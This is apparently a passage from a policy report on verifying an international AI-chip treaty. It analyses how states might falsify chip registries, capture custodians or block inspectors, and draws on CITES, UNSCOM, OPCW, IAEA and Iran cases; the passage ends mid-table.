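Inspectors knew from 2014 that Syria's declaration had serious gaps, but they found many of the missing weapons only after the government fell. A chip treaty could not wait that long, because a cheater might need hidden chips for only a few months, and the chips would be badly out of date after 12 years.

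### Why a detailed lie is easier to disprove

Baker argues that a duty to declare is useful even when a state intends to lie. The state must then give details, which outsiders can disprove more easily than a general denial, and it may contradict itself by accident, as Syria did in its statements about barite.

In Baker's example, if Russia reports the number of missiles at each base, an inspection of one base can show that the report is false. If it reports only a national total, a checker would have to know about many bases to prove the total wrong.

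The effect can be large for chips. In a register with individual entries, the state in the example has to write 6,500 false ones, each with a serial number, a date and a destination or cause of loss. Suppose outsiders can check only one entry in every 1,000, chosen at random. The chance that they miss every false entry is:

0.999⁶⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0015

They would therefore have a better than 99.8% chance of checking at least one false entry. If the state had reported only "8,000 chips exported or scrapped", they would have no individual entries to check.

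This calculation assumes that outsiders can test every entry equally well, but a government would choose lies that are hard to test. It would rather report chips as scrapped than as exported to a country that keeps good records. It could also replace thousands of small lies with one large one, such as a claim that a warehouse fire destroyed 4,000 chips. Inspectors could ask to see the debris, but they would have one event to investigate instead of thousands of transactions.

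Detailed records also contain honest mistakes. If clerks get one entry in 200 wrong, a register of 100,000 chips has 500 errors even if no one cheats, and a government caught in a false entry can blame a clerk. Comparing serial numbers across the whole country makes this excuse much harder to use, because a chip recorded in the wrong building will be missing there and turn up unlisted in another, while a diverted chip will not turn up anywhere.

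A worse danger is that inspectors given a long, careful declaration will look only at the sites it lists. Iraq's accounts were detailed and mostly accurate for the fuel at Tuwaitha, but they did not mention Tarmiya. Detail makes a false statement easier to expose, but a state that leaves out a site does not have to invent any details about it.

On balance, Baker's argument seems right, because requiring a declaration takes inspectors little effort and gives them a dated statement they can later use as evidence against the state. In North Korea's case, it also gave them a legal basis for demanding more. A false declaration reveals more when others can check more of its details.

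### Where outside records run out

Sales between companies inside the country leave the fewest outside records, and even the advance notice that the draft treaty requires would come from the host state. Inspectors could compensate by checking a larger share of recently transferred chips in person. If the manufacturer still supplies repairs or software to the new owner, inspectors might also ask it about the sale.

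When a state makes its own chips, there is also no outside supplier's record to check. Scher and Thiergart write that tracking can start either with monitoring the factories that make the chips or with accepting a state's own report and checking it through inspections. Baker proposes monitoring factories with instruments on the chipmaking machines or their power supply, and checking purchases and what leaves the factory.

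Baker's model for watching chip factory exits comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union sent teams of 30 monitors to live beside missile assembly plants in each other's territory. The monitors inspected anything leaving the plants that was large enough to hold a banned missile. A chip fits in a briefcase, so guards at a chip factory would have to search far more than lorries.

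Purchases of parts would be an important check on a factory's reported output. Suppose a factory reports making 50,000 chips, each with six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, but foreign suppliers have sold it 480,000 stacks, enough for 80,000 chips. Some stacks will be in storage and others will have failed during assembly, but the factory would have to account for the difference of 180,000 stacks. This check stops working once the country makes its own memory, and a large country under export controls has good reason to do so.

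A partner abroad can also lie on the host state's behalf. In the example, the receiving state might falsely confirm receiving all 3,000 re-exported chips, which would cut the unexplained total from 6,500 to 4,000. But it would then have to account for 2,500 chips it does not have. If inspectors count there too, the shortage would appear in that state's count instead. The lie works if the partner is outside the agreement, keeps inspectors away or can write the chips off without a witness.

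A treaty could therefore accept countersignatures only from states where inspectors also count the chips, and keep chips exported anywhere else on the sender's account. It would also need a time limit for chips in transit, since two friendly governments could otherwise list the same shipment as in transit indefinitely.

Collusion with a supplier is harder to detect because the false record begins with the sale. If an exporter and an importer both leave out a delivery of 5,000 chips, their accounts still match. Monitors at the factory could notice that more chips had left than all the buyers together had reported, and they could identify the missing 5,000 by serial number, but they could not tell from the records which country to search.

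## Compromised officials and captured institutions

An official who falsely lists 500 chips as scrapped in a chip registry may have taken a smuggler's bribe or may be following a government order. The entry could look the same in either case, but the usual safeguards against bribery do little to stop an official who is following orders.

### Bribery and orders from above

Suppose a smuggler pays a registry clerk to certify the destruction of 500 working chips. The clerk's government wants an accurate count, so its auditors, police and courts all threaten the deal. An auditor may compare the certificate with the recycling company's receipts and report the mismatch to a minister who will act on it. If the ministry moves staff between posts every year or two, the smuggler has to approach each new clerk, and one of them may go to the police. Requiring two officials to approve every scrapped chip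 makes bribery harder still. If one official in ten would accept the money, and each decides independently, the chance that a given pair would both accept is:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

If a minister orders the false certificate, both approvers obey, the next clerk gets the same order, and the auditor reports to the government that wants the certificate. The calculation no longer applies because the two officials are not deciding independently. Requiring more national signatures hardly helps, although each extra participant is another person who might reveal the order.

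A second signature becomes useful again if the signer answers to someone outside the state. An inspector from a treaty body doesn't depend on the ministry for pay or promotion, so the ministry would have to deceive or corrupt the inspector to close the entry. The inspector must also see the chips, because signing whatever paperwork the ministry sends would only make a false record more convincing.

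| Safeguard | Against an official whom a smuggler has bribed | Against an official following state orders |
|---|---|---|
| Audit by a national body | The auditor can report the fraud to a government that wants to stop it | The auditor works for the government that ordered the fraud |
| Staff rotation | The successor may refuse the bribe or notice the false entries | The successor receives the same order |
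| Two national approvers | The smuggler has to corrupt both | Both obey |
| One national and one outside approver | The smuggler has to corrupt people in two organisations | The state has to deceive or corrupt the outsider |

Many real cases fall somewhere between bribery and state direction. A minister may know that officials are selling certificates and let them continue, perhaps for a share of the money. An inspectorate can act before it knows whether the state was involved, since the 500 chips are missing either way and a treaty can hold the state responsible for them whoever falsified the record. The state's involvement matters more in the investigation that follows, because a government cheated by its own official has good reason to open its files, while one that ordered the falsification has good reason to blame a junior official.

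### Guinea's permits for great apes

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES) relies on national officials much as a chip treaty would. An office in the exporting country issues a permit before a listed animal or plant crosses the border. The convention doesn't require governments to send copies of these permits to its secretariat, the permanent staff in Geneva.

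AllAfrica reported that traders exported about 150 chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas from Guinea to China between roughly 2009 and 2011. Export permits described chimpanzees as captive-bred, a label that makes international trade much easier, but Guinea had no known facility that bred them.

CITES's *Great apes exported from Guinea to China from 2009 to 2011* (2014) records China's explanation that it allowed each import only after Guinea's permit office confirmed the export permit in writing. The office was therefore confirming permits it had supposedly issued itself. When the CITES secretariat asked the office for every permit it had issued since 2009, it received 126, none of which covered a chimpanzee or a gorilla. China's annual reports did list the imports, so there was a record of them outside Guinea.

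The secretariat began questioning Guinea in early 2011 but needed its consent to visit. Guinea invited it only after the secretariat took the matter to the Standing Committee, a group of member governments, that August. The September visit established that Guinea had never bred listed species commercially in captivity. In March 2013, after Guinea failed to deliver a report on its reforms, the committee unanimously recommended that all members suspend commercial trade with it in listed species.

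That penalty fell on the seller's country. Dialogue Earth's *Chinese mining fuels trade in Guinea's apes* objected that China, the buyer, faced no consequences, though China had stopped imports from Guinea in 2011. In September 2015, Guinean authorities arrested the former head of the permit office. The National Whistleblower Center (2019) called the arrest one of the few enforcement actions to follow the revelations. A court sentenced him to 18 months in prison for selling fraudulent permits, and the president later pardoned him.

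The prosecution suggests that officials were selling permits for their own profit, but the early release of one of the main offenders makes the state's attitude harder to judge. CITES's *Application of Article XIII in Guinea* (2019) reports that this offender served only 12 months of an 18-month sentence. Several people in Guinea told the CITES secretariat that the release was part of a routine round of pardons and might have been a mistake.

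### Two signatures on a timber permit

Guinea responded to the ape scandal with a 2013 decree requiring both the head of the permit office and its main contact person to sign each permit. When the secretariat asked for the permits issued in 2018, it received five, for biological samples from chimpanzees, and only the head had signed them. Everyone the secretariat consulted in 2019 nevertheless believed the old fraud had ended.

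In 2021 the Standing Committee made an exception to the trade suspension and let Guinea export up to 14,000 cubic metres of rosewood stockpiled before the convention's controls on the species. Guinea counted 12,882 cubic metres in its inventory that June. The safeguards looked thorough. Guinea bought security paper and stamps, kept the two-signature rule and set up a commission to supervise the exports, with members from the forestry directorate, the state timber office, customs, the gendarmerie and the national INTERPOL bureau. Customs officers were to seal the containers and escort them to the port.

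The secretariat returned in October 2023 and found both storage sites almost empty. According to CITES's *Application of Article XIII in Guinea* (2023), the permit office had issued more than 350 certificates for over 20,000 cubic metres. Guinea said it had cancelled many of them but did not supply a list. Its commission maintained, without offering evidence, that the inventory had been too low.

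The shipping company told the secretariat that it had carried more than 1,200 containers, holding about 20,400 cubic metres of timber, and had stopped accepting more at the end of August because it lacked permits for so much. A senior ministry official then confirmed that the state timber office had shipped 510 containers to China without any CITES document. Photographs from Chinese customs showed some grey or almost black logs and some reddish ones. A UN expert could not date the logs, but the secretariat later judged that the reddish ones had probably been cut more recently. Someone may therefore have mixed freshly cut wood with the old stock.

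The environment minister suspended the permit office's only two members the following week, although they kept their jobs in the forestry directorate. An office that small could meet the two-signature rule only if each official approved the other's work. The commission brought in more people, but they all worked for the same state.

It is hard to say which kind of fraud this was. A state agency shipped the undocumented timber, which suggests official direction, but the minister acted quickly once the secretariat reported its findings. By February 2025 Guinea was arranging the return of 422 containers from China but had given no detailed account of any prosecutions, according to CITES's *Application of Article XIII in Guinea* (2025). The secretariat advised members to keep the suspension and advised Guinea to focus on an anti-corruption strategy.

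A chip registry could fail in the same way if one small office certified scrapped chips and a committee of its colleagues oversaw the work. The carrier and the importing country exposed the timber fraud because they had their own counts. If a government moved chips within its own borders, there might be no outside count to check against.

### UN inspectors in Iraq

International inspectors don't work for the host state, but it can still try to bribe them, and their own governments can use them. Both reportedly happened to the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

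Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, told Reuters in 2005 that Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had offered him about two million dollars for a favourable report, and that he had refused. The story rests mainly on his word, but it is plausible, since a clean report would have helped Iraq escape sanctions that were costing it far more.

The United States used the inspections for its own purposes. UNSCOM had cameras at remote weapons sites and a radio system that relayed their pictures to Baghdad. In March 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden equipment in this system to intercept Iraqi military communications, without telling UNSCOM. UNSCOM had itself made inspection harder to distinguish from spying by asking governments to help it listen to the Iraqi security units it suspected of hiding weapons. US officials said publicly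 that their assistance had served disarmament.

Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, often when it wanted to keep them out of a building, and it could now cite American newspaper reports as support. UNSCOM had already left the country in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, but the reports made it very difficult for UNSCOM to return. UN weapons inspectors were absent for almost four years.

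The espionage had little to do with falsifying Iraq's weapons accounts, and Iraq did have hidden weapons programmes in the early 1990s. A powerful state can therefore capture an inspectorate and do great damage without corrupting the findings, because the spying gives the host state a respectable reason to end the inspections. The same could happen to a chip registry if one member used inspectors' visits to map another's data centres for a cyberattack.

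### Stealing the custodian's files

A government with no influence inside an international body may try to read its files. On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, beside the headquarters of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, in The Hague. Their hire car, parked at the hotel next door, had equipment in the boot for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network. The Netherlands expelled the men, who were travelling on diplomatic passports, and made the case public that October. Russia denied that they had been attempting an attack.

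The OPCW was then working on the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, for which Britain blamed Russia. The Dutch security services, rather than the OPCW, stopped the operation. A registry would need similar protection by its host country, which would make it dependent on that country.

Unlike the GRU officers, Iran appears to have succeeded in obtaining confidential information. In May 2025 the IAEA told its members that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said the matter dated back a few years. Iran called the accusation slander and complained that the agency had offered no proof.

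The documents Iran obtained included questions that inspectors intended to ask on upcoming visits, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). They note that the IAEA's report did not discuss how Iran obtained the documents. The remedy would depend on whether the source was a bribed employee, a hacked computer or a careless member government.

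A leaked list of the serial numbers chosen for inspection could defeat random sampling of chips. If the host state sees the list a week early, it can bring back any missing chips on it for the day of the visit, and the chance of detection falls almost to zero. Inspectors can reduce this risk by drawing the sample in the data centre after they have closed the exits.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

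A state can also pressure an international body it has never joined. The United States is not a member of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and other atrocities. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against people working for the court, citing its actions against the United States and Israel. By the end of the year his administration had imposed them on eleven judges and prosecutors. American companies and citizens face penalties if they provide services to anyone under these sanctions.

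The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost access to his Microsoft email and his British bank accounts. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his hotel booking in France. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

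An international chip registry could be more exposed than the court. American companies design most of the world's AI chips and run many of its largest cloud services. If the registry rented servers from one of them, or needed Nvidia's help to confirm that a chip was genuine, a US government in dispute with the registry could order the company to stop. China would have similar power over records that depended on Chinese chipmakers. Open-source software and a choice of hosting companies would reduce this dependence, but only the manufacturer can confirm some facts about its chips.

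### Other ways to control a registry

Four other kinds of influence would remain even if no company in the world could cut the registry off.

The country that hosts the registry's headquarters issues visas to staff and visitors and polices the building. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, who wanted to address the United Nations in New York. The General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva so that he could speak. Moving a registry in the middle of a dispute would be harder, though keeping copies of its records in several countries would help.

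Governments can delay their regular contributions or stop voluntary ones. The IAEA (2025) estimated that implementing Iran's Additional Protocol and monitoring its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal cost €10.4 million a year. Voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million, or about 44%. A donor that pays for nearly half of a programme can strongly influence how long it lasts.

In April 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the OPCW. Washington accused him of mismanagement. Bustani blamed his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which might have complicated the American case for war. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful the following year, but he did not get the job back. His successors presumably understood that a powerful member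 could end their careers.

The members of an international body may decline to act on a problem that its staff have found. In early 2025 the CITES secretariat recommended suspending Cambodia's exports of long-tailed macaques, which laboratories use in medical research. According to Mongabay's *CITES Secretariat urges suspension of Cambodian long-tailed macaque trade* (2025), five of the country's six registered breeding farms had reported more births than seemed biologically possible, which suggested that they were passing off wild monkeys as captive-bred. Mongabay's *CITES rejects proposed suspension of Cambodian monkey exports* (2025) reports that Canada, China, Kuwait, Poland and the United States, a major buyer of research monkeys, supported Cambodia's request to leave the trade under review instead.

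There was also a procedural argument for waiting, because Japan's delegate pointed out that the committee of animal experts had not yet decided on the proposal. But the delay did not resolve the doubts, and in October 2026 the secretariat still could not "confirm or rule out" fraud or corruption in Cambodia's trade (Flynn, 2026, *Cambodia was told to clean up its monkey trade*). A chip registry might face worse deadlock, since the draft AI treaty would let either the United States or China veto its technical body's decisions.

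### Does outside custody only change who is in control?

These cases support a serious argument against international custody. A weak host state that gives up its records loses the power to falsify them, while the strongest members keep their influence over the custodian's money, staff and suppliers. Those members could then use the registry to enforce the rules against some countries and not others. The weaker state might therefore prefer to keep its own accounts, even if it had no plan to cheat.

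Iran makes a version of this argument in its official reply to the IAEA, which the agency published as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran accuses the agency of relying on fabricated Israeli intelligence and serving the political aims of a few states, and defends its right to reject inspectors from countries it distrusts. Iran has an obvious interest in discrediting the agency, which had found uranium particles at undeclared sites. But many other governments share its complaint about unequal treatment, which is that Israel has nuclear weapons and stays outside the treaty.

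Each of the usual remedies addresses part of the problem. One is *mixed staffing*, in which the body recruits people from many countries and pays them itself. UNSCOM borrowed many of its experts from governments, which often kept paying their salaries. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, whose staff were UN employees, and the UN Charter forbids UN employees to take instructions from any government. This made the inspectors' loyalties clearer, but a government can still threaten an employee's family or future career at home.

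*Immunities* protect international staff from arrest and their papers from search, so a host state can't lawfully jail an inspector over an unwelcome report. They protect much less against hackers and sanctions. Because sanctions work through banks and companies, the ICC's judges lost their accounts despite their immunities.

Dual inspection teams pair inspectors from rival states. An American and a Chinese inspector might count the same racks and both sign the result, and each could report privately to their own government. Neither government could then alter the count alone. If the two inspectors disagreed, a third could recount the chips while the site remained closed. This costs more and gives each rival a close view of the other's data centres. It also would not protect a small country from a deal between the rivals.

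On balance, capture of a mixed international body seems less dangerous to the accuracy of the records than capture by the host state. The host state can control the people who keep, audit and guard the records, while a member state that wants to falsify an international record has to get past staff from rival countries. In an international body, theft and selective enforcement are more likely than an unnoticed change to the register, and several governments would have reason to complain about them.

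The advantage of international custody is smallest for the United States and China, where an AI agreement would need it most. The United States would have an enormous stock of chips, be home to the leading suppliers and probably be one of the registry's largest funders. A false American entry could therefore have supporters both in the country and inside the custodian. China would have some of the same sources of influence. Staff from a neutral country would offer the two states limited reassurance, and each would probably insist on having its own people present when inspectors counted the other's chips.

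### Informants and interviews

Every safeguard so far depends on officials and inspectors, but the people who move and run hidden chips also know the chips exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three ways to verify an agreement without new technology. All three rely on the difficulty of keeping a large group of people silent. Published contributor lists give some idea of how large such a group could be, with 287 people listed for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini.

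A conspiracy to hide chips could be much smaller. Suppose each person who knows the secret has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of 300 people will do so is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

With 20 people the chance falls to about 18%. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance drops to 26% for 300 people and 2% for 20. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues similarly judge the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes to be unclear.

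Informants face real danger. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes before he fled to Jordan in August 1995 and spoke to UN inspectors. Within two weeks Iraq admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons, and it led inspectors to a large store of documents on a farm. Kamel returned to Iraq the following February after being promised a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

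In November 2002 the Security Council tried to make it safer for Iraqis to talk by giving UNMOVIC the right to interview people without Iraqi officials present and to take them and their families abroad. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, said that by 7 March 2003 inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and only 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms. The war began before any interview took place abroad. Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so the refusals were poor evidence that Iraq was hiding any. Even a scientist with nothing to reveal had reason to avoid a private meeting that the security services might misunderstand.

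A chip agreement could make such meetings less conspicuous by making them routine. Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person contact between employees and verifiers, along with anonymous reporting and financial rewards. They would also let employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer had declared, so a technician could notice that chips registered as scrapped were still running. If inspectors met every technician at a data centre twice a year, one who reported something would not stand out. These meetings need the host state's cooperation, and Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to agreed subjects to protect commercial and military secrets.

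Inspectors could expose an informant by acting on a tip. If only six people know about a room where chips are hidden and inspectors go straight to it, the government has six suspects. Inspectors can visit several other rooms first or wait for a scheduled inspection, but the delay gives the state time to move the chips. A treaty could promise to resettle informants and their families, but this would help only those who managed to leave.

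A government that exploited the custodian's weaknesses to obtain a list of upcoming questions might also obtain the names of the people who prompted them. The registry's files should therefore not contain informants' identities at all, and a very small unit should pass on their information without revealing the source.

Rewards and offers of asylum can also attract people who invent stories. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the United States used his claims to justify the 2003 invasion. A chip inspectorate could test most tips by counting chips instead of relying on testimony, but only if the host state let its inspectors into the building.

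Automation may also weaken personnel methods. Baker and colleagues expect it to reduce the number of people needed to develop AI, and so the number who could report a violation. They suggest that people would probably still manage the work and build and maintain data centres. Maintenance staff may be more useful witnesses for a registry than managers, since they handle the chips and would know if a rack were missing.

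## When inspectors are kept out

A host state that keeps inspectors out of its data centres does not need to falsify records or bribe anyone. Governments usually start with obstacles short of refusing entry, some of which their agreements allow.

### Lawful obstacles and breaches

INFCIRC/153, the template for nuclear safeguards agreements, gives a state several ways to slow an inspection without breaking the agreement. The table lists restrictions from mildest to most severe.

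| Restriction | What the state may lawfully do | When it becomes a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Visa delay | Take the time that normal processing needs | The state stalls in order to postpone a visit, although it must grant visas "as quickly as possible" |
| Rejection of named inspectors | Object to any individual, before or after appointment | The state rejects so many that inspections suffer |
| Escorts and closed rooms | Send officials along, and confine routine visits to the agreed strategic points | The escorts delay the inspectors or close a strategic point |
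| Removal of cameras | Remove cameras it had accepted voluntarily | The state removes cameras that its safeguards arrangements require |
| Suspension | Agree temporary limits with the agency in unusual circumstances | The state stops cooperating by its own decision |
| Expulsion | Leave the NPT on three months' notice, which ends the agreement | The state expels the inspectors while the agreement is in force |

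Rejecting inspectors is especially open to abuse because the state doesn't have to give a reason. If 12 inspectors know a country's data centres well and the government rejects four, each rejection is lawful, but the inspectorate loses a third of the people who know the sites. INFCIRC/153 sets no number of rejections that counts as a breach, so the IAEA's Board of Governors has to judge whether repeated refusals are impeding inspections.

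Chips are easy to move, so a visa delay that hardly matters at a power station could ruin a chip inspection. The Additional Protocol reduces such delays by requiring multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. The draft AI treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first, so the inspectors would already be in the country.

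### Iran since February 2021

Iran has used most of these restrictions in the past six years. Under a 2015 deal with six world powers, it accepted more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required, including cameras in the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. On 23 February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring and stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had never ratified.

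A compromise kept the IAEA's cameras running for a time, but Iran had custody of the recordings and offered to release them only if the sanctions ended. The IAEA never received them.

On the same day, Iran stopped giving the agency early notice of new plants. A rule called modified Code 3.1 requires a state to submit design information as soon as it decides to build. Iran went back to an older rule, which requires it to report a plant only about 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) treats this as a breach and notes that no other state with significant nuclear activities and a full safeguards agreement does the same.

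In June 2022, after the Board criticised Iran's lack of cooperation, Iran removed 27 cameras that it had accepted under the 2015 deal. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, about a third of the agency's most experienced group for Iran. Grossi, the agency's head, called the decision disproportionate and unprecedented, though Iran's safeguards agreement lets it object to individual inspectors.

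On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed for years to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities. That day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June but cancelled when Israel started bombing Iran that day. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The agency had already stopped the inspections, but the law made them much harder to restart.

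Grossi and Iran's foreign minister met in Cairo on 9 September 2025 and agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections. According to IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*, Grossi told the Board in autumn that Iran had opened almost all the undamaged sites in Tehran. Iran did not open the bombed sites. After the Board passed another resolution on 20 November, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* quotes the foreign minister as saying the resolution had "disrupted the process of interactions and cooperation".

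In early February 2026 agency analysts noticed regular traffic in satellite images of a tunnel entrance at Isfahan. Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in those tunnels, so the agency asked to inspect them. Iran replied that the tunnels had been illegally attacked, and repeated that normal safeguards were impossible in those conditions. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped its work in Iran a second time.

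Since then inspectors appear to have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station, on 1–3 June and 12–15 September. They had no access to any nuclear facility in Iran between those visits, according to a joint statement by four Western governments (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026).

| | Last known position | What the agency could confirm in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All enriched uranium | 9,874.9 kg on 13 June 2025 | Neither the amount nor the location |
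| Uranium enriched to up to 60% | 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg | Neither the amount nor the location |
| Centrifuges | Workshops under monitoring until February 2021 | Neither the number nor whether Iran is making more |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Declared on 12 June 2025 | Neither its exact location nor whether it holds nuclear material |

Grossi has warned that the 440.9 kg of uranium could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Agency guidelines call for inspectors to verify such material every month (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*). As of mid-November 2026, inspectors had not seen the uranium for 17 months.

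Iran declared the Isfahan enrichment plant, yet the IAEA still cannot find it. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel network, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but a senior diplomat said its whereabouts remained unknown.

The agency has had its own copy of Iran's accounts in Vienna throughout. It can therefore still state the June 2025 stockpile to the nearest 100 grams, but the copy has not helped anyone find the uranium.

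### How an old count goes out of date

A count of chips would lose its value in a similar way. Imagine that inspectors verify 92,000 chips in a country whose factories can make at most 4,000 a month. The government then refuses all further access. If it neither imports nor loses any chips, the true total lies between two limits:

lowest possible total = 92,000

highest possible total = 92,000 + 4,000 × months without access

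| Months without access | Lowest total | Highest total | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92,000 | 92,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 92,000 | 96,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 92,000 | 104,000 | 12,000 |
| 6 | 92,000 | 116,000 | 24,000 |
| 12 | 92,000 | 140,000 | 48,000 |

After six months the range is 24,000 chips, about a quarter of the original count. If the state built that many H100s and put each month's output into a secret data centre at the end of the month, the chips would have done about 1.8 million chip-days of work by then. That is roughly 150 times the draft AI treaty's limit for a single training run.

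Inspectors lose track of where the chips are much faster than they lose track of how many exist. The total can grow only as fast as factories make new chips, but the state can move existing ones at any time. After six months, inspectors could not confirm the location of any chip, including the 92,000 they had counted.

The upper limit could also be too low, because it depends on what inspectors knew about the factories when they left. A government that doubled its capacity as soon as they left could have 140,000 chips after six months. The IAEA has this problem in Iran, where it cannot calculate how fast new plants might enrich uranium because it doesn't know how many centrifuges they could contain.

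An international copy of the registry would preserve the record from before inspectors were kept out. The treaty body would still hold 92,000 serial numbers, with the date and building where inspectors last saw each chip, so the government could not later claim that there had only ever been 80,000. But the copy would no longer record new chips or changes of location, except for deliveries that foreign exporters reported. Remote attestation might confirm that some chips were still running, if the state let their messages out. For everything else, the latest reliable information would come from the last outside check, so a registry should show the date of that check beside each chip.

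The old serial numbers would be most useful when inspectors returned. If inspectors found 91,000 of the 92,000 original chips and 15,000 new ones, they would know which 1,000 were missing. But unless they could reconstruct production from purchases of memory and other parts, they would not know whether the factories had made only those 15,000 new chips or had sent another 9,000 to a secret site. A recount also could not show what any of the chips had computed while inspectors were away.

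### Blocked chip checks in China

American export officials have dealt with a milder form of this problem for years. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security carries out *end-use checks*, visits to foreign buyers to confirm that they have the goods and are using them as promised. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges and attends these visits under a 2004 understanding between the two governments. If the ministry does not schedule a visit, the American officials have no right to enter.

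In October 2022 the bureau began to penalise companies when their own government blocked a check, even if the company had done nothing wrong. If the host government prevents a check for 60 days after the request, the bureau can put the company on its Unverified List. American exporters then cannot use licence exemptions for that customer and must obtain a signed statement about the goods. After another 60 days without a check, the bureau can start moving the company to the Entity List, which means exporters need a licence and will often not get one.

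The policy seems to have had some effect. By mid-December 2022 China had allowed enough checks for the bureau to take about 25 Chinese organisations off the Unverified List, and the bureau removed 27 more the following August. Russia did not cooperate, and the bureau added nine Russian organisations to the Entity List. China was also relaxing its Covid restrictions and trying to improve relations at the time, so the penalties may not fully explain its cooperation. The rule remained in force in 2025.

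The threat of being put on the Entity List works only on companies that want American goods. A laboratory that already uses Chinese chips has little to lose, and neither does a company already listed for some other reason. Arranging inspections with a ministry in advance also gives a dishonest buyer time to bring the goods back for the day. A chip treaty could still borrow the fixed deadlines, which penalize delay without requiring anyone to prove the reason for it.

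### Demanding entry to a particular site

Routine inspections cover places that the state has declared, so inspectors need a stronger power to visit other places. INFCIRC/153 provides for *special inspections*. *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (Heinonen, 2010) describes these as intrusive visits for cases where the IAEA judges a state's information inadequate.

Paragraph 73 allows a special inspection on that ground, or to check a state's report of an unusual loss. Paragraph 77 then requires the agency and the state to consult at once. The agency can enter additional locations only "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the dispute can go to arbitration, but if the Board decides that access is essential and urgent, it need not wait for arbitration and can call on the state to grant access without delay. Nobody can force entry at any stage, but if the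 state still refuses, the Board can find that the agency is unable to verify that no diversion has occurred, and report the matter to the UN Security Council.

The agency has hardly used this power. It carried out a special inspection in Romania in 1992, at the invitation of a new government that wanted to expose its predecessor's activities, and North Korea refused one the following year. Syria let inspectors visit the bombed site at Dair Alzour once, in June 2008, then turned down requests to return and to see related sites. Heinonen, who had just stepped down as the IAEA's head of safeguards, argued that the agency's reluctance to demand a special inspection was damaging its authority, but the agency never demanded one. The Board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011, and Syria cooperated seriously only after Assad fell. In a statement to the Board in September 2026, Britain welcomed Syria's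 help with questions that had been open for 15 years (Farrey 2026, *Syria*).

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the state under suspicion much less chance to object. Any member can request a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The host state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. In the meantime the inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles.

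Even so, no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, though governments have repeatedly accused one another of violations. A government that requested one would have to reveal some of what it knew, would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and might face a challenge in return. In the United States, a 1998 law also weakens the power by letting the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security.

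Article X of the draft AI treaty also provides for challenge inspections. A state would have 24 hours to admit inspectors, and during that wait officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. The draft limits these inspections to 20 a year in any one country and lets both the accuser and the accused approve the members of the inspection team.

| Power | Who can start it | How the host state can stop it | Time allowed before entry | Use so far |
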